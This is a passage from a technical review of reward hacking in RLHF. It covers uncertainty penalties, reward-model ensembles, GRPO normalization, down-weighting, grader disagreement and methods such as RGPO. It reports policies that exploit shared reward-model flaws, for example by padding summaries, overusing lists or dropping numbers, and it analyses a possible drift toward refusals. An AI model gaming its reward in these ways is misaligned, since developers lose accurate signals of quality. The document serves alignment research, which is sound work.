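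A penalty can also vary between responses without tracking which scores are reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) analyze a method that assumes a single worst-case error in the reward model's final layer and applies it to every response. The correction depends on how closely a response's features align with the policy's average features, not on how easily an error could change that response's ranking.

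### Down-weighting instead of subtracting

Down-weighting multiplies a prompt's rewards by a factor $w$ between 0 and 1. The exponent in the optimal policy becomes

$$\frac{w\,r(x,y)}{\beta} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/w}$$

so the effect is the same as raising the KL weight from $\beta$ to $\beta/w$ on that prompt alone. At $\beta = 0.1$, the unpenalized means favor A by 55 to 1. With $w = 0.1$, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and with $w = 0$, the policy stays at its reference. Down-weighting never changes which response has the higher reward, so it has no effect on best-of-n.

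The weight $w$ must multiply the reward but not the KL penalty. If it multiplies both, it factors out of the prompt's objective, and the best policy for that prompt doesn't change. In PPO as Coste and colleagues write it, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so the weight should multiply only the reward model's score.

Dropping contested prompts from training also differs from giving them a reward weight of zero, because dropping a prompt also removes the KL penalty that would directly hold the policy near its reference on that prompt. If the policy learns to comply with thousands of similar requests, it may learn to comply with the parent's request too.

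### What GRPO's normalization does

Multiplying all the rewards in a GRPO group by $w$ multiplies both each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation by $w$:

$$\frac{w r_i - w\,\mathrm{mean}(r)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The weight cancels out, though not quite exactly in some implementations, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), which add a small constant to the standard deviation for numerical stability. In a group with equal numbers of A and B, the standard deviation is 0.2. If the constant were 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 would shrink the advantages by less than 1%.

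In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out where GRPO stops changing the policy. When groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards acts like changing the KL weight from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. Multiplying the rewards by $w$ shrinks $\sigma$ by the same factor, so the KL penalty weakens as much as the reward does.

For two possible answers that the reference model writes equally often, their result simplifies to a probability of

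$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

for whichever answer has the higher reward. The size of the reward gap doesn't appear. At $\beta = 1$, the policy writes the winning answer 85% of the time, and at 0.04, the default in one widely used training library, it does so 99.96% of the time. Only an exact tie leaves the policy at its reference.

This amplifies the slight reversal calculated earlier. With rewards of 0.5 and 0.55 at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the ordinary KL penalty writes B 51% of the time. GRPO writes B 85% of the time, and without the uncertainty penalty it would have written A equally often. The effect is most obvious in groups of two, where normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes.

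A developer can preserve the weight's effect by applying it after normalization. In the original version of GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, so multiplying the advantages by $w$ does not change the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun's formula then applies with $\beta/w$ in place of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.04$, though, a weight of 0.1 reduces the winning answer's share only from 99.96% to 96%, and a weight of 0.01 reduces it to 62%. The developer can also remove the division by the standard deviation, so that weighting the rewards works as it does in the ordinary objective.

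### Which designs keep the policy near its reference

The following figures show the share of A responses to the parent's request. They are calculated from the ensemble's means and variances, with a reference model that writes A half the time and $\beta = 0.1$. The GRPO column uses Vojnovic and Yun's formula, which assumes large groups and ignores the clipping of large updates.

| Adjustment | KL-penalized optimum | GRPO with division |
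|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99.8% |
| Same amount subtracted from both rewards | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 × variance subtracted from each reward | 38% | 0.2% |
| Rewards multiplied by 0.1 | 60% | 99.8% |
| Advantages multiplied by 0.1 after normalization | 60% | 85% |
| Advantages multiplied by zero | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting the variance favors the less disputed response, and under GRPO it favors that response almost completely. It keeps the policy near its reference only if the penalized rewards are nearly equal, and under GRPO even that isn't enough. Down-weighting can keep the policy near its reference whichever response has the higher reward, as long as normalization doesn't cancel the weight and a KL penalty remains.

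Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a weight that does survive. They subtract the average estimated noise variance in a group from the observed variance of its rewards, which leaves an estimate $S$ of the real variance. If the reward of response $i$ has noise variance $N_i$, its advantage is

$$\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sqrt{S}\,\left(1 + N_i/S\right)}$$

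When every response has the same noise, the formula still differs from ordinary GRPO by a factor of $\sqrt{S}/\mathrm{std}(r)$, although Pan and colleagues state that it becomes ordinary GRPO. If noise accounts for three quarters of the variance, this factor halves every advantage, so the formula also down-weights whole prompts. In a group with equal numbers of A and B, the observed variance is 0.04 and the average noise variance is 0.55, so the estimate $S$ is essentially zero and the policy hardly moves.

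The weights may be smaller than Pan and colleagues intended, because they calculate each noise variance from the full width of a prediction interval. The calculation for a normal distribution uses half the width, so their variances are four times too large.

Weighting also leaves the group's mean reward unchanged. In Pan and colleagues' own example, four responses to a request for a brief tip have an average reward of 9.0. A padded, repetitive response scores 20 and a good one scores 8. Reducing the padded response's advantage to zero stops the policy from imitating it, but the good response is still below the average, so training still makes it less likely. Subtraction can correct this. If it lowers the padded response's reward from 20 to 5, the average falls to 5.25 and the good response gets a positive advantage.

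*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) removes individual disputed responses instead. (A different Liu group wrote the survey of RLHF.) In one version, two AI judges score each response from 1 to 5. If their scores differ by more than 1.2 points, training replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so its advantage is zero. If the judges disagree about every A response and give every B response the same score, all the rewards in the group are equal and the policy doesn't change. But if the B responses' scores differ even slightly, GRPO magnifies the differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and the policy learns from trivial differences between refusals.

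The method that Ono and colleagues propose gives each response the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|}{|A_j|}$$

where $A_j$ is the response's reward minus the group's mean, $h_j$ is the reward model's features for the response, $\bar h$ is their average in the group, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the error to guard against. The weight is low when a small error in the final layer could move the response to the other side of the group's average. It survives because their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

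If a group contains only two kinds of answer, A and B, in equal numbers, both get the same weight, so any down-weighting applies to the whole prompt. The weight is small if the reward model has learned that graders are split and gives A and B similar rewards, but it stays high if the model is wrongly confident in A.

The weights can also be negative. In one set of Ono and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the responses in each batch had negative weights, and training pushed the policy against the reward model's ranking of those responses. For the parent's request, a negative weight would make the policy more likely than its reference to give the lower-scoring answer.

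None of these weights can replace the KL penalty. If $\beta$ is zero, $\beta/w$ is also zero for any positive $w$, so a smaller weight slows the policy's movement but does not stop it. Ono and colleagues found that their policy still collapsed when the KL weight was very small. *AgentMath* omits the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which also weakens the effect of down-weighting. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A by about 1.5 before each replacement. After ten such rounds the odds are 55 to 1, the same as after one round with no down-weighting.

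## Have uncertainty penalties stopped policies from exploiting reward errors?

The calculations above took the uncertainty estimate as given, but a penalty helps only if that estimate is large where the reward is too high. Only experiments can show whether that happens. So far, penalties have worked well when reward errors came from random label noise or from unusual responses, but they have done little against response flaws that every reward model in an ensemble rewards.

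### Ensembles and random label flips

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They borrowed the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers made a second dataset in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models. The five models in each ensemble learned from the same labels and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

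In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles reached a gold reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models when no labels were flipped, and up to about 75% higher when some were. With flipped labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but selecting by the minimum score or by the mean minus the variance did not.

In PPO, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but neither eliminated it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 20 times as large, and the policy ended up with a clearly lower gold reward. Ensembles of four and five reward models worked about equally well, and both worked better than ensembles of three.

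Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the ensemble members' scores during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean score, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. This fits the idea that the unpenalized policy was moving toward responses that some members overrated. But low variance at the end of training doesn't prove that the rewards are accurate, because the penalty lowers the variance whether or not the scores are right.

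### Flaws that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. Two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used preference data from real people. In a third, the reward measured whether a source text supports a summary of it. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

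The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on both tasks that used human preference data, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further.

On Reddit summaries, most of the benefit of using an ensemble of reward models came from averaging their scores, not from penalizing uncertainty. With averaging alone, an ensemble of the largest reward models, each pretrained separately, selected responses that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference, although it helped slightly with smaller reward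 models.

During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Ratings from PaLM 2, a general-purpose AI judge, showed more of this decline than the larger reward model's scores did. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it probably shared some of their errors.

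Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific flaws in the policies trained against ensembles:

- About half of the assistant's answers took the form of lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the amount of text they copied from the post also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

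The researchers conclude that ensembles can't prevent these flaws because all the members reward them. This part of the study used the ensemble's mean, so it didn't directly test a penalty. For lists, only three of the five policies trained against individual members reached the 50% level, so a more cautious rule might have helped somewhat. But summaries grew substantially longer under every member, which would leave little disagreement to penalize.

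### How shared errors escape the penalty

Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and each ensemble member's score for a response contains two independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. All members share one error, and the other is unique to each member. With a single reward model, the highest score overstates quality by 2.50 on average. Averaging five members reduces this to 1.93 because their individual errors partly cancel. Averaging more members can't reduce it below 1.77, the overstatement that the shared error alone would cause.

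The spread of scores doesn't reflect that shared error. If all five members overrate a response by 2 points, the mean rises by 2 and the standard deviation stays the same. In this example, the spread doesn't help with the individual errors either, because the sample mean and variance of normally distributed scores are independent. A variance penalty can help only if the members' errors are larger on some responses than on others. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging worked about as well as subtracting the standard deviation.

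Ensemble members' individual errors often grow when a policy moves toward unfamiliar text, but the errors they share can grow faster. Suppose longer answers won slightly more often in the training data, and the members learned to add an average of 0.010 points per word, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Adding 300 words of padding raises the mean reward by 3 points and the standard deviation by 0.3. A penalty of half the variance subtracts only 0.045 points. The penalized reward would keep rising until the policy had added 10,000 words.

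Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all their members may extrapolate in the same way.

Dai, Chen and colleagues measured how reward models perform on such unfamiliar responses in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 pairs, and reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters learned from those labels. They called a response "unsupported" if it contained any token that, according to a model of the reward training data, would not occur at that point. They compared responses from policy training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward models agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs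 when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they weren't. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

In the same study, PPO still overoptimized four-member ensembles, whether they used a variance penalty or the minimum score. This may not contradict Coste and colleagues, who needed a KL penalty as well as an ensemble to prevent overoptimization in PPO. Dai and colleagues may have run their ensembles without a KL penalty, since they list it as a separate method. Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and does not use the spread of scores. With it, the gold reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model.

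### Cheaper estimates and more predictable training

Later researchers looked for ways to estimate uncertainty without several complete reward models. Zhai and colleagues (2024) built ensembles from low-rank adapters on a shared model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the last-layer features of a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these methods leave out the variation that comes from different pretraining. In their own tests, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining were the most useful.

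In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may only reflect the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. To limit the effect of these differences on the policy, the researchers multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward. This penalizes the policy more for moving away from the reference model when the reward is uncertain.

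They used an ensemble to train 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a larger reward model. The average score was 0.34 with the method and 0.31 with PPO, a difference that chance could explain. But the method reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that scored below the reference model from 29% to 5%.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to simulate a population with differing opinions. They told an AI judge to represent diverse people and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, with a wider range where people would disagree more. They drew each training reward at random from this range and treated the midpoint as the true value. This imitates disagreement that averages out around a known right answer, but not disagreement between two groups of raters who want different responses. The judge's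 ranges were also not checked against real people's ratings in the reported comparison.

Some of the reduction in variance may come from a stronger KL penalty. A range 30 points wide has a variance of 75, so in the objectives as the researchers write them, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is 75 times as large as in ordinary training. When they narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ratio between the two methods' variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to more uniform reward variances, but the KL penalty was also weaker on the narrower scale. Ordinary PPO with a carefully tuned KL weight would be a better comparison.

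Separately, their formula for the optimal policy is correct only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta\sigma^2)$. In the earlier example of a five-model ensemble, A has a mean reward of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, while B has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes each answer half the time, the formula gives A a probability below 1%. Subtracting 2 points from both rewards raises that probability to almost 100%, although the difference between the rewards stays the same. Solving their objective directly gives A a probability of 31% in both cases.

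Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that their uncertainty-aware version of GRPO reduces reward hacking, but they report no results from a trained policy. They tested only how well the reward model predicts recorded ratings. The model explained 54% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF for the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The best competing methods reached 53%, 77% and 95.5%.

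These results show that the method can identify reliable predictions among responses that resemble its training data, but a policy under optimization produces different responses. Pan and colleagues calibrated their uncertainty intervals on data held out from the training set and acknowledge that a severe shift during optimization could make the intervals unreliable. They leave broader tests of online training to future work.

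### Penalizing unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) showed that a penalty can prevent much of the exploitation caused by unusual answers. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its error from the reward.

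They tested the method with best-of-n selection on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored the answers by correctness. On GSM8K, when answers were selected by reward alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew to 512. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
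| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty also helped on the two harder benchmarks, even though the network had learned only from GSM8K. But on both, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The penalty helped by outweighing a poor reward model's scores, and the influence those scores still had lowered accuracy.

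In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, although the solution ignored the required format for the final answer. The penalty lowered it to 996th and raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Familiar formatting was a good guide to correctness in this case.

Larger networks that reproduced the reward model's features more closely were not better detectors. They reached final accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also reproduced the features of unusual answers, so their errors were less useful as a warning.

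This method would probably miss the disagreement about the parent's request. Language models often write both explanations of software and polite refusals with advice. Both would look familiar, so the penalty would hardly change which one scores higher.

### Grid worlds with noisy annotators

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, by Disha Singha, combines the spread of an ensemble with the variation among annotators. In its main experiment, an agent moves around a small grid. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 4 points for entering a trap, though the trap's points don't reflect the true objective. It loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step. The agent divides the estimated value of each action by one plus a weighted sum of the ensemble's and annotators' standard deviations.

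On a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, an agent trained with a standard learning method averaged 4,289.5 trap visits in the last 100 episodes. The uncertainty-aware agent made 274, which is 93.6% fewer. In a smaller grid, the standard agent made 16.2 visits. Discounting by annotator variation alone reduced this to 9, and discounting by ensemble spread alone helped more, reducing it to 4. Using both reduced it to about zero.

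Singha justifies the method by assuming that uncertainty limits the size of reward errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward used in training, $r^*$ is the true reward, $\sigma_m$ is the ensemble's standard deviation, $\sigma_h$ is the annotators' standard deviation, and $f$ increases with both standard deviations. The inequality alone doesn't rule out large errors at low uncertainty, because $f$ could be large even when both standard deviations are zero. Trusting low-uncertainty rewards is justified only if $f$ is also small when both are small, which means that large errors can't occur where the models agree with one another and the annotators do too. The padded summaries in *Helping or Herding?* are evidence against this assumption for models, and the CPR labels in *SpecEval*, on which every AI judge made the same questionable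 call, are evidence against it for graders.

The simulated annotators are designed to disagree most in the traps. All three report the true reward plus random noise, and the third annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere. The typical standard deviation across the three is therefore about 0.61 in a trap and 0.22 on any other square. Moving the extra noise to a harmless square, or to the goal, would test what happens when disagreement and error occur in different places. Singha's main text describes an annotator who consistently finds the traps appealing, but the formula in the appendix doesn't include that bias.

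Some of the paper's visit counts are also hard to reconcile. Another table covers the same grid and the same last 100 episodes, but lists 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for the new method. The percentage reduction is similar, but the counts are roughly 30 times smaller.

The agent also seems to have avoided the traps partly by failing to reach the goal. Episodes on the large grid last at most 80 steps, so one that ends at the goal earns at least 2.1 points, and a direct walk to the goal earns about 8. The uncertainty-aware agent averaged 1.23, so it can't have reached the goal every time. On the 6 by 6 grid, its average true return was −4.0, which is exactly the total penalty for 40 steps, the maximum length of an episode there. Singha proves that learning with the discount converges, but not that the resulting policy is good.

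The paper also tests simulated walking robots, but no language models, and language differs greatly from a grid. The agent can visit each of the grid's 100 squares many times while the simulated annotators supply a reward. A language model constantly writes responses that nobody has rated, so another model would have to predict how much raters would disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, the best models that did this scored an AUROC of only about 0.65.

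An agent in a grid can also walk around a trap, but a policy has to respond to a contested prompt somehow. If half the graders prefer that it explain the monitoring software and half prefer that it decline, either response goes against half of them.

### Why random flips differ from real splits

The table lists the source of reward errors in each study and what the penalties achieved.

| Study | Source of reward errors | Measure of true quality | Result |
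|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Limited data, with or without 25% random flips | Gold reward model | Prevented overoptimization, with a small KL penalty in PPO |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Human preference labels and distribution shift | Larger reward model and AI judge | Less hacking, but shared flaws remained |
| Dai and colleagues | Distribution shift | Gold reward model | Ensembles still overoptimized |
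| Banerjee and colleagues | Differences between reward models, or simulated random opinions | Larger reward model, or midpoint of the judge's range | Similar average, fewer bad policies |
| Pan and colleagues | Errors in predicting recorded ratings | Recorded ratings | No policy results |
| Yu and colleagues | Distribution shift | Correct answers | Less loss of accuracy with many samples |
| Singha | Deceptive rewards, with extra annotator noise in traps | Trap visits and true return | 93.6% fewer trap visits |

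Only Eisenstein and colleagues clearly trained policies on rewards learned from human preferences, so real disagreement among raters may have contributed to their results. They don't say how much, and none of the seven studies breaks down its results by rater agreement. The stable PPO runs with the two-threshold reward model also lack this breakdown.

Random flips can match the average rate of disagreement without matching its pattern. Suppose raters are unanimous on half of all items and evenly split on the other half. One side of the even splits then makes up 25% of all votes, the same share that Coste and colleagues flipped. But random flips leave every item with an expected 75% majority for the gold model's choice, so the best-fitting reward margin is about 1.1 on every item, instead of zero on the contested half and very large on the rest.

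Flips at this rate also weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose everyone agrees that declining (B) is the better response to requests like the parent's, and a developer randomly flips a quarter of 400 labels. B still wins 300 to 100, a margin of 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.12. The ranking is correct, and more labels would make it more certain.

Now suppose the developer flips no labels, but 60% of graders think the specification favors explaining the software (A), while its writers would choose B. A wins 240 to 160, with a margin of 0.41 and a standard error of 0.10. An ensemble trained on resampled labels would show slightly less spread than in the first case, although it now prefers the response the writers would reject. Subtracting such a small uncertainty wouldn't change the ranking, and collecting more labels would make the ensemble more confident.

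Real disagreements among graders can also follow patterns that a policy can learn, whereas random flips tend to cancel out over many similar items. If most graders repeatedly favor compliance on one kind of request, every member of an ensemble can learn that preference, and so can the policy. If the writers ruled against compliance on those requests, the policy's compliance is an error with high reward and low estimated uncertainty.

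A small change to Coste and colleagues' design could test this difference. A developer could draw each label at random from one of two gold models that agree on most prompts but consistently disagree on one recognizable type. The developer could then train policies with and without an uncertainty penalty and track both gold rewards separately on the agreed and disputed prompts. Repeating the experiment with random label flips, at the same overall share of conflicting labels, would show how much of the penalty's benefit depends on the noise being random.

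## When is a penalty the wrong response to disagreement, and what could replace it?

Even if a reward model, unlike the ensembles above, measured disagreement among graders perfectly, the developer would still need a reason to subtract it from the reward.

The winner's curse is the reason to penalize a reward model's uncertainty, but it doesn't apply to a perfectly measured split among graders, which contains no error for the policy to exploit. If half of all graders would approve of response A, which explains the monitoring software to the parent, then A's correct approval rate is 0.5, and a penalty would make that score wrong. Hahami and colleagues write that the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Subtracting disagreement changes the goal of training, so it needs a separate justification.

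### When the penalty measures disagreement

Suppose approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, and a share $q$ of all graders approve of a response. The mean is $q$, the variance across graders is $q(1-q)$, and the penalized reward is $q - \lambda q(1-q)$.

| Graders who approve | No penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.35 |
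| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer could arrive at $\lambda = 5$ without meaning to be so strict, because the convention $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ gives that value at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that half the graders approve of then scores below an answer that nobody approves of, even though no grader prefers the second answer. This happens whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of graders who approve. The variance causes this problem because it grows when a few graders start to like an unpopular response. The minimum, a lower quantile and the exact worst-case formula never lower a reward because a grader's opinion improved.

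Even at $\lambda = 1$, the penalty can override a majority. Suppose 70% of graders approve of A, and every grader gives half marks to a vague answer that says only that raising teenagers is hard. After the penalty, A scores 0.49 and the vague answer scores 0.50. At $\lambda = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, if the reference model writes both equally often, the optimal policy writes the vague answer about 4,900 times as often as A.

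The less divisive answer may also be a refusal. In the earlier five-model example, the penalty made the policy switch from explaining the software to refusing. But graders disagree about refusals too, as the MultiPref data showed.

The strength of the penalty also determines how much each grader's opinion counts. The exact worst-case formula weights each possible reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$, so when the possible rewards are different graders' scores, the graders who like a response least get the most weight. Suppose six of ten graders score response A at 1 and four score it at 0. The four objectors have 40% of the weight in a plain average, but under the formula they have 64% at $\beta = 1$, 83% at $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. Hahami and colleagues say the ratio of the adversary's $\beta$ to the policy's reflects "the desired degree of pessimism". When the spread comes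 from graders, that ratio also determines how many supporters it takes to outweigh one objector.

Taking the minimum over graders gives each one a veto, so the rule gets stricter as the panel grows. If each grader independently objects by mistake 5% of the time, a response that all of them actually approve of will get at least one objection 40% of the time with ten graders and 99% of the time with a hundred.

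### The case for caution anyway

A defender of the penalty can reply that some mistakes are much worse than others. A policy that always causes a harm of 0.1 and a policy that causes a harm of 10 once in a hundred responses have the same average, but most people would rather deploy the first. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that a limit on average harm is often inadequate for this reason. It proposes requiring the trained policy to make high-harm outcomes less likely than they are under the reference policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objective that maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of sampled responses instead of all of them.

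Both methods guard against bad responses, whether or not graders disagree about them. Disagreement is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm. Five graders who object to A because it could help an abusive parent produce the same variance as five who object because it is wordy. A developer worried about the abusive parent can train a separate model to predict harm and limit the predicted harm, as Safe RLHF does, without penalizing every answer that divides graders.

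The other reply is that a reward without a penalty also favors one side. When one reward model learns from pooled labels, the policy follows what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an implicit aggregation rule. After a 6 to 4 split, as calculated earlier, the policy can end up almost ignoring the four dissenting graders. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that averaging presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact. It extends this argument to reward models only as a hypothesis, since its evidence covers one boundary in one dataset.

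This second reply is correct, so $\lambda = 0$ needs as much justification as any other value. But the reply doesn't support the variance penalty in particular, because developers usually tune $\lambda$ to get the best gold reward, and a single gold reward contains no information about how much weight a minority should have.

### Whether penalties lead to more refusals

Searches found no study that measures how often a policy refuses with and without an uncertainty penalty. The closest evidence concerns general performance, not refusals. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that too much pessimism underrates good policies and leads training to exclude them. Dai and colleagues warn that using the lowest score in an ensemble can reduce performance because it is so conservative. The alcohol example from the PURM experiments points away from a penalty increasing refusals,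 since the ordinary policy was the one that refused.

The drift toward refusal is therefore a prediction from the formulas. Anyone who already trains policies with such a penalty could test it with little extra work by counting refusals of harmless requests at the same KL divergence from the reference model. They would count separately for requests on which graders disagree and requests on which they agree.

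### Four reasons for a 5 to 5 split

The ten labels on the parent's request could be split because ten are too few to show which answer most graders prefer, some graders were careless, the specification is unclear, or the graders want different things for parents and teenagers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts carelessness and unclear guidelines as noise, which better procedures can usually remove. It argues that disagreement rooted in people's beliefs is signal, which developers should record and analyze. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues traced most splits to style or underspecified tasks.

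A penalty treats all four causes the same way. The alternatives below are more selective, but each can also do harm if a developer applies it to the wrong cause.

### Giving unreliable pairs less weight

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which changes the training data before the policy learns from it. RGPO assumes that every comparison has a hidden true label: A is better, B is better, or they tie. For each rater, it estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater votes for B when A is truly better. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses them to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the labels, and repeats until neither changes much. A rater's reliability is their average probability of giving the right label.

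RGPO then discards the comparisons that it judges to be ties and weights the others by how far reliable raters agree. If $H$ is the entropy in bits of the reliability-weighted vote, the weight at the default setting is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1 - H) + 1\big)$$

A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 6 to 4 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, and an even split gets 0.50. A contested comparison that passes the filter therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one. The policy also learns it as an outright win, because the weight multiplies the pair's loss without changing where that loss is lowest. If the pair were the only training item, the best margin would still be infinite.

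RGPO suits disagreement caused by careless graders. In the earlier example where four graders firmly prefer B and six answer at random, the six will also disagree with everyone else on other items, so RGPO will rate them as unreliable and can recover B as the answer. But suppose the five graders who put the teenager's privacy first are in the minority on many similar items. RGPO will rate them as unreliable too, however consistent they are. If their reliability is 0.5 and that of A's supporters is 0.7, A gets 58% of the weighted vote, and RGPO would probably record it as the winner. Huang and colleagues say the hidden label isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but training treats it as one.

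RGPO improved most results on two general benchmarks with AI judges. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref by direct preference optimization (DPO), it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The relabeling contributed more than the weights. On Llama, RGPO scored 45.4% without the weights and 42.5% without the relabeling, which is below ordinary DPO. None of the tests measured performance on contested prompts separately.

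RGPO can use existing labels, but it needs several per item and, ideally, a record of who gave each one. HelpSteer2 has no such record, so the researchers treated each rater's position in the list of annotations as an identity. MultiPref does identify its raters, but the least reliable ones were mostly people who had labeled very few items. Training on MultiPref took about 19% less time per epoch with RGPO than with the baseline. RGPO also had 19% fewer pairs to train on, because it discarded 29% of the pairs as ties and the baseline discarded 12%. This is a simpler explanation for the time saved than the focus on better data that Huang and colleagues partly credit.

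### Asking people about selected cases

If ten labels are too few, a developer can buy more, but not for every item. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose which items get more labels. The method looks for items where the reward model conflicts with the policy as it was before reward training, and it doesn't use disagreement among raters.

For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, eight in the main experiments. The method standardizes the rewards and log-probabilities of those responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes the absolute difference between the two for each response. It selects a prompt if the average difference is above a threshold and the two rankings of the responses agree poorly. People then judge responses to the selected prompts, and the developer refits the reward model before training the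 policy. The thresholds are demanding, since an average difference above 1.6 is possible only if rewards and log-probabilities are negatively correlated, meaning that the reward model tends to give higher rewards to responses the policy is less likely to write.

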